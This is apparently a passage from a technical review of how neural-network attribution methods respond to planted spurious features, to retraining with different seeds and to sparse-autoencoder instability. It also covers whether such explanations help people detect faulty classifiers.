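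High attribution for an unfamiliar mark can be correct if the mark disturbs the network. The networks trained without marks are the best example. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.87 when half of each class had the mark. The animals in the pictures were the same, so the mark must have changed the networks' outputs. The networks therefore relied on it in the sense used here, even though they had learned nothing about cats or dogs from it. Clark and colleagues say they can't completely rule out unfamiliarity or informativeness as contributing causes.

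An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues has a similar problem. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing the top left corner of every training image with the same patch of random pixels. Since the patch was useless for telling the classes apart, they expected it to get almost no attribution. RectGrad and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, gave it little, but all the other methods they tested gave it a substantial amount. However, the patch never varied during training, so the network was never trained to ignore changes to it. The network may therefore have responded strongly to such changes, in which case a gradient method that reported this would have been right.

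The networks trained with marks on half of each class are a harder case for the methods, because their AUROC was 0.89 with or without marks. Discarding the signs of the scores may be part of the reason for the high values. Suppose a linear network gives one pixel a weight of $+1$ and its neighbour a weight of $-1$, and the mark raises the brightness of both from 0.2 to 0.7:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
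|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mark | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| With the mark | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |

The absolute attribution more than triples, even though the mark as a whole has no effect on the output. Each score is correct for its own pixel, since changing that pixel alone would change the output. But the sum of the absolute scores doesn't measure the importance of the whole mark. Adding up the signed scores would show whether the same thing happened in the real networks. The signs were also the part of the Integrated Gradients maps that depended most clearly on the network in the random-weights test.

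The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Clark and colleagues used the software's default settings, with a baseline of zeros, which represents a black picture in the original colours and a white one when the colours are inverted. If the mark raises a pixel's brightness from 0.3 to 0.8, the gradient times the input grows by a factor of 2.7 even if the gradient stays the same. With inverted colours, the same change is from 0.7 to 0.2, and the score shrinks by more than two thirds. The reversal may therefore come from comparing the same picture with two different baselines, and both scores can be right for their own baseline.

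Neither point weakens the warning for developers who use default settings and look at absolute scores, as is common practice.

The experiment was also limited in range. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and the epsilon version of LRP are closely related, so the five methods amount to fewer than five independent tests. The experiment did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which both passed the 2018 controls, or LIME. The networks had only three convolutional layers and were trained on 6,720 images. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one type of network and did not tune the methods, but they argue that tuning usually requires known answers, which real applications lack.

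The horse photographs suggest that both the network and the mark can affect an LRP map. The neural network in that study had learned from far more pictures, and its map did not highlight the tag, although Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same alpha-beta version of LRP with the same settings. If prominence alone determined the map, the tag should have stood out too. But the tag was a small line of text, while the logo on the cats and dogs covered an eighth of the picture, and the evidence from the horses is mostly individual examples. An experiment that varied the size of the mark and the amount of earlier training separately could show which matters more.

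Visual prominence is also a problem for known-answer tests. A method that favours bright areas will find a bright artificial lesion in a brain scan whether or not it describes the network correctly. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings. Testers using existing data can at least report the score of an edge filter and the score of the same method on a network for which the feature was useless. For marked cat pictures, Integrated Gradients scored 1.89 on the network that had learned to use the mark and 1.72 on the network trained on balanced marks. The edge filter scored 1.79, so the score of 1.89 is not clear evidence that Integrated Gradients detected the network's use of the mark.

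## Repeating the explanation across retrained models

Comparing a network's map with a control network's map assumes that two networks trained in the same way would get similar maps, but often they don't. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different networks. These networks can be equally accurate and still rely on different features.

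### Two copies of one feature

The smallest case is a linear model of two features that always have the same value:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

If both features equal 5, the output is 5 whatever the split between the weights. A model with weights (0.9, 0.1) and one with weights (0.1, 0.9) therefore make identical predictions on such data, and no accuracy test on that data can tell them apart. The gradient map of a linear model consists of its weights, so the two maps rank the features in opposite orders. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same proportions and 0 for maps at right angles, is

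$$\frac{0.9\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.9}{0.9^2+0.1^2} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 0.22$$

Both maps are faithful. At the input (1, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the first model's output by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1, as the maps indicate. But neither map shows which feature matters to the task. Suppose $x_1$ represents a wolf and $x_2$ represents snow, and every wolf in the training data stands in snow. The first model then gives a wolf on grass, the input (1, 0), a score of 0.9, while the second gives it 0.1.

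The random starting weights determine which model training produces. The loss on this data depends only on $w_1+w_2$, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts at (0.5, −0.3) adds 0.4 to each weight and ends at (0.9, 0.1). Training that starts at (−0.3, 0.5) ends at (0.1, 0.9). A penalty on large weights would pull both models towards (0.5, 0.5), but the penalty would cause that even split, so it would not be evidence about wolves.

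The weights (3, −2) also add up to 1. A map of that model would show snow as evidence against a wolf, even though the model makes the same predictions as the other two.

### Underspecification and the Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Japanese film that shows four different views of the same murder. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some kind whose loss $L$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best:

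$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

The models in the set may have completely different designs. Underspecification is a narrower term. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) uses it for models that have the same training data, model type and settings, and differ only in their random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices.

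Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of the broader kind in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They trained several types of model to predict who would default on a loan, then shuffled one variable at a time and recorded how much each model's loss rose.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
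| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Logistic regression depends heavily on the last variable, but the additive model doesn't depend on it at all. The variables probably overlap a lot, since an outside risk estimate likely reflects the same credit history as the other two. Rudin and colleagues also list label noise as one cause of large Rashomon sets, so noisy labels can make explanations less repeatable and accuracy harder to measure.

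### Early evidence from retrained networks

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and 39 colleagues published a study of underspecification in image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language systems and predictors of clinical risk. They trained several copies of each system, usually changing only the random seed for the starting weights, and checked that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. They also ran stress tests on properties that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. According to D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, the copies varied far more on the stress tests than on the ordinary data, sometimes by an order of magnitude. The seed substantially affected how sensitive image classifiers were to pixelation, language models to gender, medical imaging models to the type of camera, and clinical predictors to physicians' behaviour.

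The study is relevant to attribution maps, although these stress tests didn't use them. If one copy of a network is highly sensitive to camera type and another is barely sensitive to it, the two rely on different features, so faithful explanations of them must differ.

To study the explanations directly, Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features and kept the best 3%, whose validation accuracy ranged only from 93.3 to 93.6%. At some inputs, these networks agreed closely on the prediction while their gradients pointed in very different directions, so a tester can't infer from matching predictions that the explanations will match. On three data sets about insurance and credit risk, they found that Shapley values from equally good models could contradict each other about whether a feature had helped or hurt the same applicant.

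They also worked out when this can happen in a linear model. The Shapley value of feature $k$ is its weight times its value, so it changes sign only if the weight does. The weight can vary within an interval around its best value, and the interval widens as two features become more correlated. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, a model fitted by least squares, and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in mean squared error, the width works out as

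$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the interval's width is 0.20 for unrelated features, 0.46 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.42 for a correlation of 0.99. If the best weight is 0.5, the interval at a correlation of 0.99 runs from −0.21 to 1.21, so the weight is positive in some acceptable models and negative in others. At a correlation of 1, as with the duplicate features, the interval is unbounded.

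### Which random choices change the maps

A more recent preprint, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), separates the sources of randomness. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another only the order of the training examples, and in a third only the dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. In a fourth pool all three varied, as they do in ordinary training. Three of the data sets were tables, for which the researchers used small networks with two hidden layers. For the other two, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing pictures), they used a convolutional network.

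For each input, they took pairs of networks that predicted the same class and measured how many of the highest-scoring features the two maps shared:

$$S_k = \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ of map 1} \,\cap\, \text{top } k \text{ of map 2}|}{k}$$

They used the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features and repeated the comparison for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that covers parts of the input.

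The maps generally overlapped least when the networks had different starting weights, and overlap was similarly low when everything varied at once. Networks that shared their starting weights and differed only in data order or dropout had more similar maps. These differences were clear on tabular data and weaker on images. On images, the accuracy tolerance also hardly mattered, so comparing only the most accurate networks would not have made the maps agree much more.

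Little of this showed in the networks' accuracy. When everything varied and training used batches of 32 examples, the CIFAR-10 networks averaged 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet on up to about half of the test pictures, at least two acceptable networks predicted different classes. The disagreement is less severe than that figure suggests, because a picture counts even if only one of the 100 networks differs from the rest. If each network independently departed from the majority on 0.7% of pictures, at least one of the 100 would do so on about half of them.

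The weaker differences on images are hard to interpret. Apicella and colleagues can't say whether the data or the network design caused them, because their image networks also had a different design. They suggest that chance agreement may contribute, since the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 307 numbers, but two random maps share 10% of their top 10% on average, whatever the size of the input. A more likely problem, already seen with edge filters, is that two maps can overlap because they come from the same picture. Measuring the overlap between maps from untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from the picture itself.

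Retrained models should start from different weights, because someone who changes only the data order will probably underestimate how much the maps can differ. The same may be true of someone who repeatedly fine-tunes one pretrained network, since all the copies start from largely the same weights.

### Attention in eleven training runs

In these experiments, the maps may have differed because the networks relied on different features. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues rules this out. In the beer reviews with random labels, only the articles "a" and "the" could predict the label. In a harder version, the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random, so a network had to use the first-half articles to predict the label.

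They trained 11 networks, all over 97% accurate. The first put all its attention on those articles, which by itself looks like a success for attention as an explanation. Across all 11, however, the informative articles, which made up 4.1% of the words, received on average 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7%.

The share can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation that large suggests that a few runs were very different from the rest. One run at 93% and ten at about 8% would give almost exactly these figures. If the researchers had stopped after the first network, they would have reported that attention highlights the right words.

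When they swapped the halves so that only the second-half articles were informative, those articles received 12.0% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 8.4%. The uninformative articles in the first half received about as much.

The variation may come from the design of the networks. Before the attention step, each word's internal representation already includes information from the words around it. A network can therefore pick up the evidence from "the" at the position of the next noun. It would then really be attending to the noun, but the attention weights would be misleading about which word mattered. Differences in reliance on other words can't explain the variation, because every network had to rely on the informative articles.

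### Neurons and internal features

Some explanations refer to a part of the network instead of a part of the input, for example "neuron 412 detects lesions". The number identifies a neuron only within one trained network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so nothing in training favours one numbering over another. After retraining, a tester has to look for a neuron that behaves like the old one, and such a neuron may not exist.

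Even within one network, a neuron's label may hold only for some images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined a classifier of skin lesions. In its training data, 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. Some neurons responded to the lesion, some to patches or other irrelevant areas, and some to both. A neuron that responded to both focused on the centre of the lesion when there was no patch and on the patch when there was one. Someone who studied this neuron only on images without patches would have labelled it a lesion detector.

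They then retrained the last layer on a small set of images in which patches were equally common in both classes. Retraining set 96% of the layer's weights to zero and raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%. The layer no longer used the neurons that responded only to patches, but it still used some mixed ones. The evidence for the three kinds of neuron is activation maps for selected examples, and Le and colleagues accept that such maps may be inaccurate.

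Retraining may also have introduced a new spurious feature. None of the malignant images had patches, so the researchers had to paste them on. In both classes, the retrained classifier did much better on images with patches than on those without. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Because single neurons often respond to several things, researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first network's internal state $h$ with a long list of features $z$, only a few of which are active at once:

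$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that keeps most of the features at zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the internal state. This training also starts from random weights, so the features can differ between runs even when the network under study stays the same.

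In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model. Only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's internal state, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75%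 of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The result doesn't show progress over the earlier 30%, because the two studies used different language models, numbers of features and matching rules.

Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features were more often tied to spelling and punctuation, and stable ones to phrases or broader groups of meaning. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the internal state less accurately.

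Although the unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the internal state each time, so the autoencoders did find something. Similarly, many different pairs of arrows can describe the same flat surface, and none of them is the correct pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they squeezed into a plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As in the duplicate-feature problem, the data determine only the total, and how it is split between features is left to chance.

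In a control using a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of that random network's features could still score well, so a convincing description is no evidence that a feature will reappear when the model is retrained.

Both studies kept the language model fixed, so they don't show what would happen if someone retrained it. An explanation that names an autoencoder feature depends on two random processes, training the network and training the autoencoder, and these experiments measured only the second. A claim such as "feature 9,031 causes the diagnosis" should therefore be reported with the share of autoencoder runs in which a matching feature appears and the measured effect of changing that feature. A claim meant to apply to retrained networks is safer if it is about something in the input, such as the patch, because a tester can add the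 patch to an image and run any network on it.

### Separating two sources of variation

When two maps of the same picture differ, the cause may be the attribution method or the networks. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad all use random samples, so they can give different maps even for one fixed network. A tester can separate the two sources as follows:

1. Choose the pictures, the class to explain, the settings of the method and one number to compare, such as the share of attribution on a hospital tag.
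2. Run the method several times on one network, changing only the method's own seed.
3. Retrain the network with new seeds for the starting weights, the data order and any dropout, and keep the networks whose accuracy is within a tolerance chosen beforehand.
4. Run the method the same number of times on each of these networks.
5. Compare the spread between reruns on one network with the spread between networks.

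The second spread needs a small correction, because the average of a few reruns still contains some of the method's noise. If $W$ is the average variance between reruns on one network, $R$ is the number of reruns, and $V$ is the variance between the networks' averages, the variance due to retraining is approximately

$$B = V - \frac{W}{R}$$

Two invented cases with five reruns per network show how to read it, with all figures as standard deviations of the tag's share:

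| | Between reruns on one network | Between the networks' averages | Due to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second case | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the first case, the map of one network is repeatable, but the tester can learn little from it about the next network. In the second, most of the variation comes from the method, and the tester can reduce it by drawing more samples per map. The plain gradient uses no random samples, so its first spread should be practically zero.

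A large spread between networks could still arise because the networks rely on the tag to different degrees or because the method responds to differences that don't matter. To find out which, the tester can add the tag to images without one and record how much each network's output changes. If the networks with the largest changes also have the most attribution on the tag, the maps reflect a real difference. If every network reacts about equally and the maps still vary, the method is at fault, or at least people are misreading it, as with attention on the beer reviews.

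Retraining takes a lot of computing, so testers will want to know how few networks are enough. If one training run in ten produces an unusual network, the probability that none appears is 59% in five runs, 35% in ten and 12% in twenty. Similar maps from five networks are therefore weak evidence that maps don't vary, although five networks can be enough to show that they do.

How much the variation across retrained models matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging the one network a hospital uses needs only that network's map. A researcher who wants to learn about a disease also needs the maps from the retrained models. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that produced the data.

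### Averaging over models

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models to make explanations more consistent. For the duplicate features, averaging the two maps gives (0.5, 0.5), which changes much less from one set of training runs to the next than a single map does.

Whether the average is faithful depends on which model the hospital uses. If it averages the outputs of ten networks, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient of the combined system, as long as both averages use the same kind of output. If it uses only one of the ten, the averaged map may describe none of them. For example, the weights (3, −2) and (−2, 3) also average to (0.5, 0.5), although each model counts one of the features as evidence against the class.

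Averages also hide differences that a developer could use. Suppose a hospital tag receives 80% of the attribution in five networks and none in five others. The average is 40%, the same as if the tag received 40% in all ten. But in the first case, the developer may already have five networks without the flaw and could choose one of them. Similarly, the 2020 underspecification study found that averaging models' predictions often improved stress test results, but where the models differed a lot, the average could do worse than the best single model.

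Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing averaged maps with their standard deviation, or with the share of networks in which each feature ranks near the top. They would also mark an input as uncertain when good networks disagree on it. This seems right, and it takes almost no extra work once the networks exist. D'Amour thinks that averaging doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the data don't determine which model is right. He would add requirements, such as stress tests that a model must pass, or collect better data.

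### Stable maps and shared mistakes

If the maps barely change across seeds, the explanation is repeatable but not necessarily correct. A method whose output depends mostly on the input image, as an edge filter's does, will also vary little across seeds, so the tester should run the comparison with random weights before taking stability as a good sign.

Agreement between methods has the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the autoencoder features of GPT-2. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature and measured how far GPT-2 shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The attributions had correlations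 below 0.3 with the size of that shift and did not reliably predict its direction.

The comparison is a little unfair to the methods. The attributions explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, so an attribution could be right about the classifier and wrong about GPT-2. Still, anyone who checked only whether the three methods agreed would have thought they were reliable.

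Even an explanation method that is faithful to every network can produce a stable but misleading map if all the networks make the same mistake. Suppose a tag marks every pneumonia X-ray in the training data and is easier to learn than the signs in the lungs. Networks trained from a hundred different seeds may well all rely on the tag, and their maps will then be both faithful and consistent. Changing the seed changes the network's starting point but not the link between tag and diagnosis. To break that link, the tester has to change the data, for example by covering the tag in every image before retraining.

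## Using explanations to find spurious features

Covering the tag helps only someone who already knows that the tag is a problem. An engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee X-rays may never have thought about hospital tags. If a colleague suggests the tag, she can make a map for a tagged X-ray and check the corner where the tag appears. Otherwise, she has to search the maps for anything odd, without knowing which images to pick or what an odd map would look like. A method that works well for confirming a suspected feature may therefore be useless for finding one that nobody suspects.

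### Planted features and pairs of networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested confirmation and discovery separately in their 2022 study, which introduced the spurious score. They planted the tag, stripes or blurred background in the hand X-rays and in the images for two other tasks: sorting knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis and naming a dog's breed from ten options. For each task, they compared faulty networks, which relied on a planted feature, with normal ones. Each figure is an average over five networks with different random seeds.

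For attribution maps, they defined three measures, all based on the structural similarity index (SSIM). The ideal map in the table gives all the importance to the planted feature.

| Measure | Maps compared | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty network's map of an image with the feature, and the ideal map | high |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks' maps of the same image without the feature | low |
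| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks' maps of the same image with the feature | low |

Known-signal detection covers the case where an engineer has been told about the tag, while cause for concern covers the case where she hasn't and is looking at ordinary images. If the faulty network's maps look just like a normal network's, she can't tell from them that anything is wrong. A variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map to check whether the method highlights a tag that the network ignores.

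These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

### How to read the similarities

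As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On this scale, all four methods detected the known tag at least moderately well. But the normal networks' maps also resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks ignored the tag or nearly did. The gap between the two rows is the evidence that a method detects reliance on the tag, and it ranges from 0.09 for the gradient to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients.

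On the other tasks, the gap was sometimes even smaller. For SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, the scores were 0.49 and 0.48. For the gradient on dog photographs, the normal networks scored 0.76 and the faulty ones 0.71, so the maps looked more like the ideal map when the network did not rely on the tag.

The similarity measure may be part of the problem. SSIM compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results, and two blank windows count as identical. If a tag covers 5% of an X-ray, the ideal map is blank over the other 95%. An entirely blank map, which misses the tag, would then score not far below 0.95. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found something similar when they scored invented maps for a task with simple shapes. A perfect map scored 1.000 for known-signal detection, and pure noise scored 0.965. But two random images can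 have an SSIM close to zero, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, so the result depends heavily on how the maps are scaled and how much of them is blank.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods they were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, so the faulty and normal networks' maps did differ on untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. I think they are probably right, but the low scores don't establish it. An engineer with one network has no normal counterpart to compare it with, and she couldn't infer from a difference between two maps that a tag caused it. Retraining alone can also change a map considerably, so interpreting a similarity of 0.37 requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are.

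Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.75 is less ambiguous. Its maps hardly depended on the network that produced them, as in the tests with random weights. It was the best of the four methods at detecting the known tag and the worst on every other measure, as one would expect of a method that highlights a tag whenever one is present.

For the other three methods, the two networks' maps were more similar on tagged images than on clean ones. Adebayo and colleagues take this to mean that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than a justified concern. However, a tag adds the same sharp-edged shape to both pictures, and that alone could make the maps more similar. The comparison with the ideal map is better evidence of false alarms, but some attribution on the tag may be correct, since a network with a low spurious score can still react slightly to the tag. Either way, highlighting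 on the tag was weak evidence that a network relied on it, as Clark and colleagues later found for their logo on images of cats and dogs.

Even with a perfect method, the engineer has to come across the feature. If 1% of the X-rays have a tag and she looks at $n$ randomly chosen maps, at least one of them shows a tagged X-ray with probability

$$1-0.99^n$$

This is 63% for 100 maps and 95% for 300. She also has to compute the map for the class that the tag marks, as Adebayo and colleagues advise, because a map for another class may not show the tag's effect. Someone who suspects the tag can meet both conditions with a single image.

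### Why blur is harder to find

The methods did much worse on the blurred background. Known-signal detection on hand X-rays fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, and the highest score on any task was 0.35.

A spurious tag is much easier to find than a spurious background blur, partly because an attribution map can only show where something is. Anyone who looks at the highlighted place can see the tag. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike in value, so no single pixel is blurred, and changing one pixel does not make the background sharp again. Even if a method gave all its scores to the background, an engineer would probably wonder what was in it and might never consider its sharpness.

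Integrated Gradients was also at a disadvantage because its black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, and much of the background of a hand X-ray is dark.

Using SSIM also puts the methods at a disadvantage. The ideal map for blur is a solid area covering the background, while gradient maps tend to be speckled. A speckled map could have most of its attribution on the background and still have a low SSIM with the ideal map. The share of attribution inside the background, which Zhou and colleagues used for their planted features, would have been a fairer test.

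The study's appendix also gives a second set of results for blur on hand X-rays, with scores of 0.49 to 0.92 under a label that it doesn't define. If the label refers to the same comparison with the ideal map, as it appears to, the two sets of results contradict each other, and the study doesn't explain why. The general argument about blur doesn't depend on these numbers, but I would want to see the experiment repeated before relying on their size.

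### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, the concept-based method in the study, requires the user to name each concept. For hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the parts that doctors use to judge age, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and the researchers added the planted features as further concepts. For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal states for images with the concept from those for other images. This gives a direction $v$ in the internal state $h$. The sensitivity of the class score $f_k$ to the concept is

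$$\nabla_h f_k \cdot v$$

A positive value means that moving the internal state towards the concept raises the class score.

When the researchers included the planted feature among the concepts, a statistical test separated the faulty networks from the normal ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for blur. When they left it out and compared only the medical concepts, the test found no significant difference for any of the three. A network that relies on the tag may respond to wrists and finger joints in much the same way as any other network. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution methods, but someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

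Another method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and that it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Ranking the training examples has a similar limitation. The study used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more in training:

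$$I(x_{\text{test}},x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula is hard to compute for a deep network, so the researchers applied it to a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings describe the network only approximately.

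Given a tagged X-ray, the method ranked more tagged training images near the top for a faulty network than for a normal one. An engineer who looked at those images could well notice the tag, but she would have to start with a tagged X-ray.

A common quality check for such rankings would have misled her. It measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, assuming that a sound network should treat images of the same class as similar. This share went up in the faulty networks because every tagged training image was in the pre-puberty class, so a network that grouped images by their tags also grouped them by class.

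### Two studies of people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the classifier's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

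| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and knew about possible spurious features rejected the faulty classifier. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants who hadn't been told about these features.

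The explanations were ineffective if the goal was to get people to reject the faulty classifier, but they did have some effect. Among people who hadn't been told about the spurious feature, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal classifier a median of 3, so they may have been more sceptical of both classifiers. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median was one point lower for the faulty classifier than for the normal one. A reviewer who is unsure about a classifier might at least ask for another test.

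A one-point difference on this scale is small, though. People who had been told about spurious features and saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 and the normal one a 3. Knowing about spurious features can hardly make a faulty classifier more attractive, so medians can probably shift by a point by chance.

An earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues, from 2020, found a somewhat more encouraging result. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how ready the classifier was for sale. For a normal classifier, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For one trained on a spurious background, they were 2, 2 and 3.

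With each method, most participants said that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the classifier. They rejected classifiers with other faults, such as wrong training labels, much more firmly because those made visibly wrong predictions. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can name every breed correctly as long as the feature is present, so the map is the only sign of the fault.

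The ratings in the 2020 study may have been lower because the spurious feature was the whole background, which is easier to notice on a map than a small tag or a slight blur. All the participants saw maps, so there is no way to tell how they would have rated the classifiers without them.

### Differences that a trained detector can find

People may overlook information in the maps. To test this, Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier, a detector, to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a normal network. They object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures can't be compared across types of explanation, because SSIM for maps and a statistical test for concepts have different units. A detector's accuracy has the same meaning for every type, and 50% is always chance.

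For each of three planted features (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to name simple computer-generated shapes. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind. They then tested it on new images and the other 30 networks of each kind, so it could not succeed by memorising individual networks.

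The mathematical idea is that the detector's loss measures how different the two sets of explanations are. If half of the explanations come from faulty networks and the loss is in bits, then

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}} + \text{excess}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two never overlap. The excess is the part of the loss that a better detector could avoid. In practice, this excess was too large to ignore, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead. A detector that does no better than chance may therefore have missed a difference that exists.

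The table gives the range of accuracies over the three planted features. The "hardest images" don't contain the planted feature and belong to classes it never marked. dSprites and 3dshapes are collections of simple shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
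| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

The maps for 3dshapes are the most striking. A detector could use the map of an unmarked image from an unrelated class to detect that the network had a spurious dependence somewhere, and it was almost never wrong. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have revealed the dependence to a person.

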